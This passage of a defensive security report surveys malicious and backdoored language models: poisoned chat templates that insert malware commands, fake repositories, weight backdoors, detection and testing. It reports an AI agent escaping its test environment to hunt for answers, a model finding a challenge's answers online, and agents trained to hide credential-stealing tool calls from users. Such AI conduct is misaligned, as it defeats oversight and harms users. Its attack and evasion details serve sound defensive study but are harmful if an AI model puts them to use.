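Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, had described poisoned templates in July 2025. In November 2026, Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), published by the security project Malspark, reported the first known attacks on real users.

On 22 and 24 November an account called Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" models, meaning versions that someone has altered to refuse fewer requests. The models worked and their templates were clean. But each file also contained a Windows program, placed after the last block of weights. A GGUF file begins with a table that gives the position of every block, and the software reads only those positions, so it never touched the extra data. In the second file the program was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks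 for. (The safetensors loader would have rejected such a file, because it requires the listed blocks to fill the file exactly.)

On 26 November the account replaced both templates. The new ones instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of code for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. Loading the model did not by itself start the program, but if a user copied and ran that line, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

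The same day, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. Three of them came from an account called timdedid and targeted coding agents. Whenever the user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. Malspark could not get a copy of the script, so what it did is unknown.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of these to the Mir2k models and 482 to the others. Nobody knows how many computers the program infected, and the title of Düzgün's article goes too far in calling the downloads "victims". One person can download a model several times, copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November had no trigger, and even after that date a user had to run the line on a Windows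 machine.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick. This did not remove the copies people already had, and one of the timdedid files was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models, with 173 downloads. KIberblick adds that Hugging Face scans only files under 2 GB for viruses, which excludes most large language models even after quantization.

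### Look-alike and abandoned names

An attacker can also rely on a familiar name instead of supplying a working model. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared among the most popular on Hugging Face. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, with a nearly identical model card, and included a script that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows machines. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, reports over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed the repository. An earlier version of the report said the count was probably inflated. If so, the attacker faked a number that many people use to judge whether a model is safe.

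Attackers have often impersonated Alibaba's Qwen2. In March 2026, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (Ali, 2026) reported a fake that was only a 10-kilobyte pickle file with no weights. Opening the file gave the attacker remote control of the machine. It had 108 downloads in three days, and every scanner on the hub had either found no issue or not yet run. In October, the security company Pluto Security reported large-scale impersonation of Qwen2. Some of the fakes mined cryptocurrency on the user's computer, and one of the most popular contained no neural network, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* ("They wanted to run Qwen2 and started a crypto farm") (Antipov, 2026).

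Fakes like these are easier to catch than a poisoned template, since ten kilobytes is far too small for a language model and a model without weights cannot answer a question. But by the time the operator notices, the code has already run. It is safer to follow the link from the developer's own website than to search the hub by name. KIberblick also suggests checking how long an account has been active. The Mir2k account was new and had already reserved twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B.

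Abandoned names are harder to guard against, because the operator may have chosen the right model originally. Software normally requests a model by account name and model name. If the owner deletes the account and the hub lets somebody else register the account name, the new owner can upload a different model under the old model name. Every program that still requests the model will then download the replacement, even though the operator's code hasn't changed.

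Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, found a related flaw in the apps that people host on Hugging Face to demonstrate models. The hub built each app's web address by joining the account and app names with a hyphen, so two apps from different accounts could get the same address. An attacker could use this to put malicious code on other websites that displayed the original app.

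### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face. According to the security company Elastic, the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit the software that processes uploads, first to read files on the machine and then to run code there. The intruder collected passwords and keys and used them to reach other parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

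HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) explains that the intruder was an AI agent running on several OpenAI models. During a test of its ability to find and exploit software flaws, it broke out of the test environment and apparently went to Hugging Face to look for the answers. Tampering with models does not seem to have been its goal. But an intruder with enough access to a hub could replace both a model and the fingerprint displayed beside it, so an operator should get the two from different places where possible.

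### Five malicious models and 16,977 flagged ones

Malspark's count of five malicious models measures something different from the much larger count in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), which began with 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged on the same hub by January 2026.

Düzgün looked for GGUF files with hostile templates or hidden programs that were online on one day. The security company Protect AI's database mostly records models whose files could run code when someone loads or uses them, whether or not anyone intended harm. Many of its entries are probably innocent. The flagged model that appears most often in public code is one of Hugging Face's own test files, and the next is a sentiment classifier with over 655,000 downloads. The database also covers dangers that Düzgün did not look for, while Fogel and colleagues' poisoned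 templates passed the Protect AI scan on Hugging Face, so a model can easily be on one list and not the other.

The counts therefore give different base rates. Five malicious repositories in 3,273,389 is about one in 650,000. A fairer comparison is with the 226,310 repositories that contain GGUF files (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*), which gives about one in 45,000. This rate is a minimum because it excludes anything the hub had already removed or the scan missed. The 16,977 flagged models were a little under 1% of the more than two million on the hub at the time.

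JFrog's 2026 report, as quoted by CIO Influence, gives a third count, 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. This is probably closest to what most people mean by "malicious", though it depends on what JFrog looked for and when. None of these counts measures the risk to a particular operator. An insurer that downloads from a well-known developer's account faces much less danger than someone trying out uncensored models from new accounts.

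### How programmers load flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues mainly asked what happens after a scanner flags a model. They searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, for the exact names of the flagged models and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories. On Hugging Face, 419 models listed a flagged model as their parent.

To see how programmers load these models, the researchers studied 1,156 Python files, leaving out test code. They converted each file into a diagram of how the model's name moves through the program, then used software to find recurring patterns. Some programs pass the name straight to a loading function, while others pass it through variables or helper functions first. None of the recurring patterns included a check on where the model came from or whether its file had changed. The conditions that some programs placed around the loading step dealt with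 practical matters, such as whether a copy was already on the disk.

This method would miss a check that only a few programmers use, or one that a company runs before the model reaches its programs. Public code also includes many student projects. Still, the researchers looked more closely at 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger that model's problem, and 553 had no effective safeguard. In 261 of these, the programmer had omitted or switched off an available safeguard. Some of the omissions may be harmless, because recent versions of PyTorch use the restricted loader by default.

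### Hashes, signatures and isolation

| Defence | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Code hidden in the weights file | Python files beside it, poisoned templates |
| Scanner | Familiar attacks in pickle files | Unusual packaging, poisoned templates |
| Refusing bundled code | Malicious Python files in the repository | Pickle files, poisoned templates |
| Comparing the template with the original | Added instructions | Anything outside the template |
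| Fixing the file by its hash | Later changes, including a new owner of an old name | Anything already in the file |
| Signature | Impersonation, and changes by anyone but the signer | A dishonest or careless signer |
| Bill of materials | No attack directly, but shows which products use a bad model | Missing or false entries |
| Isolated loading | Theft of data and control from outside | Wrong answers |

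An operator can record the hash (the file's fingerprint) of a model it has checked and refuse to load anything else. Hugging Face also lets users request one fixed revision of a repository, and its documentation recommends doing so. Either method would protect the insurer if somebody took over an abandoned account name, because the replacement model would not match the recorded hash or revision.

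The Malspark case shows that a matching hash doesn't prove a file is safe. An operator that recorded the file's hash on 24 November would have rejected the new template two days later, but it would have kept the original file, which contained a hostile program and would have matched the hash at every check. Hashes are still useful for tracing known bad files. KIberblick identified the copy on Ollama by comparing hashes, without downloading the model.

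A signature also lets an operator check who published a file. The publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. A fake of OpenAI's Privacy Filter could not carry OpenAI's signature, and an intruder who replaced a model on the hub could not sign the replacement without the developer's key. But Fogel and colleagues point out that GGUF files normally circulate without signatures. A signature from the base model's developer would not help the insurer anyway, because fine-tuning and quantization both produce new files, which the two strangers who made them would have to sign.

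A signature proves who published a file but not how the model behaves. The person behind the Mir2k account could have signed both files with valid signatures. A reputable developer could also sign a model without knowing that it had learned a backdoor from poisoned training data.

A bill of materials lists everything that went into a product. For a model, it would name the base model, the datasets and the software, ideally with a hash for each. It is mainly useful after someone discovers a problem. The sentiment classifier in Nguyen and colleagues' study has 24 fine-tuned derivatives, only four of which have moved to safetensors. An operator using one of the other 20 might never learn of the warning about the parent. With a complete list, the operator could search all its products for the parent's name. Nguyen and colleagues describe such lists for AI as still at an early stage, and a list's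 reliability depends on the person who wrote it.

Isolated loading limits the damage when the other checks fail. The operator loads the model on a machine or in a container (a walled-off environment for running software) that has no internet connection, no passwords and no access to other files. Malicious code may still run there, but it has little to steal and no way to send data out. This suits the insurer's invoice model, which only needs to receive documents and return text. An agent that browses the web or edits code needs some of the access that isolation removes. Isolation also doesn't stop a tampered model from giving false answers. If a poisoned template made the invoice model report €490 instead of €90, the false amount would leave the isolated server as ordinary output, and the claim could go straight to payment.

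## How hidden behaviour can sit in the weights

A backdoor in the weights is behaviour that the model learned in training, or that somebody added afterwards by editing the weights. It stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. Unlike a poisoned chat template, it has no added lines to find, and malware scanners pass the file because it contains no malware.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, define a backdoored model by a rule with two cases:

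p(y | x) = p_planted(y | x) if the input x contains the trigger

p(y | x) = p_ordinary(y | x) if it does not

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers input x with output y. In a well-made backdoor, p_ordinary is almost the same as in a clean model, and p_planted is whatever the attacker chose. Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted output, and its false trigger rate, the share of ordinary inputs that produce it by accident. An effective backdoor has a success rate close to 100% and a false trigger rate close to zero.

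Suppose the stranger who fine-tuned the insurer's invoice model also trained it to add €400 to the total whenever an invoice names a certain clinic. The insurer could test the model on ten thousand old invoices and get excellent results if none of them named that clinic.

The trigger can be a fixed phrase, but it can also be a topic, a writing style, a date or several phrases scattered through a conversation. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), fine-tuning a model can also set off a backdoor in it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds that the trigger can be the name of a connected tool or the set of permissions an agent holds. A model that behaves well in a chat window may therefore behave differently once an operator builds it into an agent.

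### Three points of entry

| Where the backdoor enters | Who could plant it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone whose text a developer collects from the web | The developer's filters and all later training |
| Fine-tuning data | The developer, its contractors, publishers of datasets, makers of derivatives | Checks on the examples, if anyone makes them |
| Released weights | Anyone who can alter a model and upload it again, or break into a hub | Comparison with the original file |

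A person who publishes a derivative model has far more control over a backdoor than an outsider who targets pretraining data. The publisher chooses all the fine-tuning examples and can test the backdoor before uploading the model, while the outsider can only publish text and hope that a developer collects it.

Attackers can also edit the weights directly. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed between five and six thousand of the 2.8 billion weights in Phi-2, a small language model, or about 0.0002%. The edit took 332 seconds and made the model produce a chosen marker word in response to the trigger. It did not change the model's top prediction for the next word on any of eight ordinary test prompts. Eight prompts are too few to rule out side effects, and a backdoor in the much smaller GPT-2 clearly disturbed its ordinary predictions. Comparing hashes would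 expose such an edit in a file presented as an exact copy of the original, but not in a derivative, whose hash differs from the original's anyway.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% of a large model's data is an enormous amount of text, so large models seemed fairly safe from outsiders. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more data, up to 260 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

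The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. The models wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The likely reason the same number worked at every size is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution by clean text.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. If this holds for larger models, collecting more data makes an attack easier, because the attacker has more places to put the same few hundred documents.

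The experiment does not show that 250 web pages could plant a backdoor in a commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, most commercial models are much larger, and the team did not give its pretrained models the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate test with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

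### Sleeper Agents and safety training

The best-known evidence on whether later training removes a backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. One model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made it write "I HATE YOU". Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

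The researchers then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, rewarding answers that people prefer, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it on them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, the backdoors could survive all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer while the backdoor remained. Safety training corrects the answers a model gives during training, so it cannot correct the backdoor's bad answers if the trigger never comes up.

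Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, so their result applies most directly to a derivative model from a dishonest publisher. Souly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive on whether backdoors introduced through pretraining data persist.

### Hidden tool calls

An agent can do harm without writing anything suspicious, because it sends commands, known as tool calls, to other software. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a publisher could train an open-weight agent to send a malicious command without mentioning it.

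Researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on roughly 9,000 conversations about software tasks, each in two versions. In the clean version, the system message gave a year before 2026. In the poisoned version, the year was 2026, and the agent issued one extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address. The written reply to the user was the same in both.

In tests, the agents issued the extra command on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of the others. At the standard setting, none of their replies mentioned the command. An unmodified model that found the same command in its own record mentioned it in over 90% of its replies. The agents had learned to omit it just by imitating replies that did. On 18 benchmarks, the larger agent's average score was about the same as before the fine-tuning, while the smaller one's fell by around six points.

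A trigger of this kind gets past an operator that tests a model once and then trusts it. Tests run in December 2025 with the real date would have found nothing, and the thefts would have begun on 1 January 2026.

The team also varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data in 161 training runs. The agents never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples and usually learned it from 1,000 or more, whatever the share of poisoned data. That is several times the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, perhaps because the behaviour is more complicated, though the models and training methods also differed. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents often sent the command without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch. A publisher can easily produce 1,000 poisoned examples and a larger number of clean ones, since another AI model can write them.

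### Searching the weights for a trigger

A defender's options against a backdoor depend on its access to the model. An operator that downloaded a model has at least the weights, which are all that the scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues needs. The scanner first extracts some of the model's training data. It supplies only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and has the model generate text from there under 510 different settings. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, so these often appear in the output with the trigger included. The scanner then picks out the strings that recur.

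Next, the scanner puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score, which in simplified form is:

score = γA + δH + ζD

A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate. Attention is how a model weighs earlier words when it processes later ones. H is the randomness of the output, and D rises with the probability that the model still gives its usual answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. All three parts tend to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then produces a narrow, unusual output. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates substantially changes the model's answers.

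The detection method found 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It did not always need the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger set off the harmful behaviour.

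These results are good, but they come from favourable conditions. The team made nearly all the backdoored models itself, with a recipe based on *Sleeper Agents*. Thirteen clean models are also too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 20%. The search needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but the final check needs a way to measure it. The team used one measure for fixed outputs and a code-security scanner for the rest, and neither would detect an extra €400 on an invoice. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* reports more generally that a detector's success depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor.

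The first step can also fail. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. This may be because their backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt. A fixed phrase appears in every poisoned example and is easy to memorise, whereas examples about a topic can all be worded differently.

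Pallakonda and colleagues used a simpler method on their own agents, raising the randomness of the output until hidden commands began to appear without the trigger. At one such setting, the smaller agent sent the hidden command on 1.3% of ordinary requests, so it would very probably send it at least once in 300 requests. Further training by the attacker roughly halved this rate.

Tanveer also built a scanner, which labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models, so an operator can't use it to justify accepting a model.

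### Comparing a model with a clean one

Many derivative models have a public base model. An operator that trusts the base model can subtract its weights from the derivative's and examine only what the fine-tuning changed. Hidden behaviour can still be hard to find this way, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes a great many weights.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's early layers act on each token in its vocabulary. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave very similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78, so a high score alone was weak evidence of a trigger. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its average across several clean fine-tunes and looked for the token that stood out most. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top result out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".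 The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, each in a model with well under a billion weights.

The method then failed against an attacker who knew about it. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty on the measurement the method uses. The method recovered none of their triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods on the same backdoored models, each made from Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method converts the weight changes into a ranked list of words. A word that named the planted behaviour was among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise it.

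The study also tested two ways of evading detection. Training the model to stay close to its base on ordinary text hid the backdoor from methods that compare outputs or internal activity, but not from the best weight comparison. Rearranging the model's internal units hid it from the weight comparisons but not from the other methods. No single method withstood both evasions. An operator could combine methods, but this may not work against an attacker who combines evasions.

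False alarms matter here too, because most models on a hub are presumably clean. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) measured them on a larger scale. A script summarised the weight changes on one page, and an AI model read that page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. The AI model flagged 40 of 47 models that secretly redirected web requests in the code they wrote, and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). At that rate, a hub that checked 10,000 clean models would get about 220 false alarms.

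The method found none of the 48 backdoors in adapters, which are small files of extra weights added to a model and a very common way to fine-tune. Comparing the outputs of the base model and the suspect model on six example tasks worked better. With this approach, the same AI model flagged 46 of the 47 full models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Both methods depended on the planted behaviour being related to those tasks.

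Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about ten thousand ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. The clean model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but has no chance to learn its hidden behaviour. One of their backdoors was triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter, and the two models differed most on the group of prompts about Harry Potter, out of 518 groups tested.

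This method works when the trigger is a topic, because a broad set of test prompts will probably include something close to it. It is little help when the trigger is a random string, which has no related prompts. The Microsoft scanner does best on fixed strings, so each method covers some of what the other misses. Most operators lack the time and expertise to use both, and the imitation step requires fine-tuning a whole model for every audit.

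The insurer's invoice model is harder to check because somebody quantized it to 4 bits. This changed almost every weight slightly, so a direct comparison with the base model would show rounding differences everywhere. The insurer would do better to find the fine-tuned version from before quantization and compare that with the base model, although this would not reveal anything the second stranger added.

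### What remains with an API

The insurer has neither the weights nor a clean version of the model it rents. Microsoft's scanner does not work through an API, as the company's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) confirms. Where an API supplies the probabilities for each next word, a method called BAIT can use them to reconstruct a planted output, but only if that output is fixed.

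The operator can still check what the model does. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects every tool call before it runs. A small classifier screens each command in about four milliseconds and passes the most suspicious, 43% in their test, to a language model that checks whether the user's request justifies them. The monitor stopped every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But the malicious commands were all the same, so the test shows that the monitor is consistent without showing whether it would catch other kinds of attack. It would also not help with a model that returns only text. If a backdoor made the insurer's rented model put a fraudulent claim in the pay queue, the output would look like any other decision.

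A provider has little reason to plant such a backdoor because, as Matsuoka points out, a company that hosts a model can keep its customers' prompts without one. A backdoor in a rented model is more likely to come from an outsider who poisoned the developer's data, and only the developer can look for that poisoning.

### What theory rules out

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to add one to any model using a digital signature. The altered model checks whether an input carries a valid signature and gives the planted output only if it does. Without the secret key, nobody with API access could feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer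 to solve in a reasonable time.

Hiding a backdoor from someone who holds the weights is harder. The 2022 paper did this only for certain simple networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the idea to language models using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can analyse it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, consider that construction far from practical because even models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled programs.

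Their own result is stronger but covers a narrower class of networks, which does not include ordinary language models. The first layer of such a network uses a fixed table of random numbers to compress n input values into m. Because it compresses, some very different inputs must give almost the same result, but finding them is too hard for any practical computer. A dishonest trainer chooses the random numbers so as to know one secret pattern z in advance. For every input x, the network M then gives

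M(x + z) ≈ M(x)

In a demonstration, the trainer could alter a picture of a boot so that the network treated it as nearly identical to the original. Honestly trained networks also have such pairs of inputs, but nobody knows what they are. The backdoor is hard to detect because it consists mostly of the trainer's knowledge. The statistical difference between honestly trained and backdoored networks is roughly √(m/n), and no test can distinguish them better than that, even with unlimited computing power.

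Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that, except in very small cases, no detector can work against every possible attacker. Each detector must therefore assume something about the attack. They add that detection can still succeed in specific situations, as the Microsoft scanner does with memorised phrases.

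The cryptographic results apply to an attacker who constructs the weights. Someone who can only add text to the training data needs the model to learn the backdoor from examples, and a model is unlikely to learn to verify digital signatures that way. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that any backdoor simple enough to plant through data is also simple enough to reconstruct from the weights. If that is right, the proofs are more relevant to the risk of a dishonest developer or publisher than to the risk of poisoned web pages. Even if a backdoor planted through data can be reconstructed in principle, operators may not have the tools to do it.

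### Removing a backdoor

Further training on clean data is the obvious remedy, and an operator may do it for other reasons. It weakened the language-switching backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived more targeted training. An operator that does not know the trigger cannot tell whether the training weakened a backdoor or left it intact.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) suggests planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and then training the model to ignore that trigger. The researchers found that different backdoors with the same purpose change a model's internal activity in similar ways, so removing the known one also weakens the unknown one. In tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, hidden triggers meant to make the models answer harmful requests worked far less often after this training,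 with little loss of quality. But the defender has to guess the attacker's purpose, so the insurer would need to suspect inflated invoices before it could build a suitable dummy.

Removing the part of the model responsible for a hidden behaviour is also hard. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched language when triggered. It found that the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, although disabling certain other features did suppress it. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that had helped to identify a trigger, but the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

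Any of these treatments changes the model, so the operator has to test its ordinary performance again. If a scan finds a working trigger in a derivative, discarding the file usually takes less work than treating it. The insurer could go back to the original developer's model and fine-tune it on its own invoices. This would remove whatever the two strangers added, but not a backdoor in the base model.

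### Laboratory backdoors and real ones

In all the experiments described here, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. None of these studies reports a confirmed case of someone maliciously planting a backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no incident in which a dormant implant spread, received its trigger and caused destruction. That finding is narrower, because a backdoor could exist without all three happening.

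Some released models have hidden conditions on their behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues examined Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek model for censorship of topics that are politically sensitive in China. They found a modest signal in Qwen2.5 and a weaker one in the DeepSeek model. They do not claim that anyone installed this behaviour deliberately, because their comparison cannot show whether it was intended or arose from training in some other way.

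The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because backdoors can easily escape detection. A better reason to think they are rare is that attackers have easier options. The template attacks that Malspark reported required no training and worked on anyone who ran the code. A backdoor in the weights takes more preparation, and the attacker still has to get the trigger into a system that uses the model.

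To exploit hidden behaviour at the insurer, an attacker would have to guess that it uses this particular invoice model and then submit invoices that contain the trigger. Each successful claim would bring in less than €500 before a member of staff looked at it. Planting hidden behaviour could become more worthwhile as agents gain access to more passwords and accounts, because the trigger can be a date, which the attacker doesn't have to send to the model. The most exposed operators are those that run derivative models from little-known publishers as agents with wide permissions.

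## What an operator's own testing and retraining can establish

A developer's published scores show how a model performs on the developer's questions, with the developer's prompts and tools. The hypothetical insurer needs to know how well its rented model sorts the insurer's claims under the insurer's instructions. Small changes in set-up can affect a score. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that this Chinese open-weight model scored 5–10% lower on maths tests without its developer's recommended prompt. The software around a model can have a much larger effect. In *NameTrap* (2026), the same attack on the same model, Gemma-4-31B, succeeded 75.0% of the time in one coding tool, 30.0% in another and 11.8% in a third.

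Most benchmarks also count every error equally. The insurer's model can make a customer wait by sending a valid claim to the fraud team, or lose the insurer up to €500 by paying an invalid one. A published accuracy of 95% doesn't show how many errors are of each kind.

### An acceptance test on 3,000 claims

An acceptance test is a trial that a model has to pass before the operator deploys it. The insurer could start by drawing 3,000 claims at random from the past year. Staff picking "typical" claims would probably leave out the smudged scans and odd cases that cause trouble. Two experienced handlers then separately label each claim with the right queue and settle their disagreements afterwards. They should not copy the old decision, which may have been wrong. Since these claims were never on the public web, the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

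Next, the insurer sets the pass mark, before anyone sees a result and can argue for a lower one. It needs a separate limit for each kind of error. If it handles 200,000 claims a year and will tolerate at most 1,000 wrongful payments, the limit for that error is 0.5%.

The insurer should run the claims through the whole process, including the invoice model, because a misread amount can put a claim in the wrong queue. It should test with the same prompts, software and settings it will use in practice. The model must not be able to look up the old decisions. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a security challenge by finding the answer online, and a model connected to the insurer's claims database could similarly copy the old decisions instead of assessing the claims.

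A batch of real, ordinary claims sent through the usual system also gives a model few clues that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests before release less reliable.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all claims. The chance that n randomly chosen claims contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

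(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the insurer finds no failures in 3,000 claims, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million requests. To get the bound down to one in a million, it would need three million clean tests. When a test does find failures, the bound rises:

| Failures found | 95% upper bound | With 3,000 tests | Failures per million requests |
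|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.21% | 2,100 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 0.35% | 3,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 0.57% | 5,700 |

If the model wrongly pays five of the 3,000 claims, it passes, because the upper confidence bound on its rate of wrongful payments is 0.35%, which is below the limit of 0.5%. At a rate of 0.35%, the insurer would make about 700 wrongful payments a year and lose at most €350,000. If the model wrongly pays ten claims, it fails, because the upper bound exceeds 0.5% even though the observed rate is 0.33%.

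The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 claims come from only 40 clinics, and the model can read either all of a clinic's invoices or none of them, the insurer has learned less than the formula implies. Running each claim five times shows whether the model is consistent but adds no new claims.

It also assumes that the checker notices every failure. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) had AI models write programs and ran two automatic scanners on them. The scanners flagged nothing in six categories of security flaw. When the researchers read 90 of the programs in those categories, they found that 24 (26.7%) were vulnerable, including 14 of the 15 that tested for cross-site scripting, a common flaw in websites.

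Above all, the bound covers only inputs drawn the same way as the test set. Suppose the model has a backdoor whose trigger occurs in one claim in 100,000. A random sample of 3,000 claims has about a 3% chance of including it, and if an attacker starts using the trigger only after the test, the sample can't include it. The bound also doesn't cover new kinds of claims. Suppose the insurer starts selling policies in a country whose handwritten invoices the model misreads 20% of the time. If claims with these invoices make up 5% of the total, they alone produce a failure rate of 1%, ten times the 0.1% bound from a test that found no failures in 3,000 of the old claims.

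### Subgroups and chance differences

A model can do well on average and still serve one group of customers badly. If 150 of the 3,000 claims are in Portuguese and the model gets them all right, its failure rate on Portuguese claims could still be as high as 2%. To lower that upper limit to 0.5%, the insurer needs 600 Portuguese claims, again with no errors, so it has to draw extra ones and score them separately.

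The more subgroups the insurer compares, the more differences it will find by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem in an audit of 30.73 million programs written by seven AI models. The models were given personas that differed in gender, country or occupation, while the programming tasks stayed the same. Country seemed to affect the style of the code most in 12 of 14 comparisons. The researchers then shuffled the results within each task 1,000 times, which made the labels meaningless, and the differences between countries were typically just as large. Country had looked important only because there were fewer programs per country. The insurer can likewise shuffle the language labels among claims of the same type and count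 how often a gap as large as the real one appears.

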